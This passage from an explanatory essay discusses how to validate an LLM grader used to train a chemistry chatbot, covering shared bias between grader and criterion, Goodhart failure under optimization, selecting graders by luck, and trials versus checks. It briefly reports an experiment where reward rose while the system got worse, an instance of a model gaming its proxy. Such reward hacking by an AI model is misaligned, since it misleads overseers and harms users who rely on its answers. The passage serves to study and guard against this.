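The criterion may itself be a poor proxy. Malik and colleagues had two language models judge each answer to the factual questions in RewardBench 2 and kept the label if both agreed, with only spot checks by people. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write the reference explanations and decide whether other models' reasons matched them, although they checked its decisions against human annotators. Gemini 3 Pro's own mismatch rate of 1.7 percent on RewardBench 2 is therefore weak evidence of how well it reasons.

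Errors that the grader and the criterion share can make a bad grader look good. Suppose the grader's score and the chemists' mark are each the sum of correctness, a shared bias toward confident answers, and independent noise. If each of these has a variance of 1, scores and marks correlate at 0.67, while scores and correctness correlate at 0.58. If the variance of the shared bias doubles, the correlation between scores and marks rises to 0.75, but the correlation between scores and correctness falls to 0.50. Collecting more marks from the same chemists would not reveal this. The company would need a criterion without the bias, such as the results of running the reactions for a few answers.

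A check also covers only the kinds of answers in the sample. A good result before optimization can show that the proxy tracks the goal on ordinary drafts, but it can't rule out a later Goodhart failure. The company can extend the check by having chemists mark the highest-scoring drafts from a very large pool, and by repeating the check during training.

Comparing many graders on one sample can also make an invalid grader look valid. Suppose the company tests 20 graders on 85 questions, and none of them has any correlation with correctness. If their errors are independent, the best will still show a correlation of about 0.20 on average, and there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will look statistically significant. By choosing the grader with the highest correlation, the company optimizes the validity estimate itself and selects for luck. Changing the instructions for a single grader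 20 times and keeping the best version creates the same problem. The company should choose a grader on one set of questions and report its correlation on another.

### Checking or simply trying

These tests can take more work than simply using the grader and watching what happens. In the chemistry example, the trial with 55 questions requires marking 110 drafts, while the correlation requires marking 170. At ten minutes each, that is about 18 hours compared with 28. For training, a short trial is probably also better evidence than accuracy, because accuracy has predicted results poorly. A company with little money could start with the altered answers and the reward variance, which cost almost nothing, and then go straight to the trial.

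But watching works only if someone observes the goal, so it doesn't avoid the effort of measuring the criterion. In the experiment by Lai and colleagues, the reward rose steadily while the system got worse, and only separate tests revealed the decline. If the company relied on students' complaints, it would miss the mistakes that students didn't recognize.

A failed trial is also little help in deciding what to change. The grader might reward length, misjudge one topic, or score the drafts too similarly for training to work. Each problem needs a different fix, and testing the grader on altered answers and checking its results by subgroup can distinguish them.

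How much checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm a failure would do and whether anyone can reverse it. Manheim recommends effort in proportion to a metric's importance, and accepts that ease of measurement sometimes matters most, as long as people choose the easy metric deliberately. A brief trial may be enough for a grader that ranks drafts in an internal test. If students will study from the chatbot's answers before an exam, the company should check the grader first, because correcting the chatbot afterward won't help students who have already taken the exam. Simply using the proxy and watching for problems was a much worse option for the drugs that suppressed premature heartbeats, because without a placebo group doctors could easily have missed the extra deaths.
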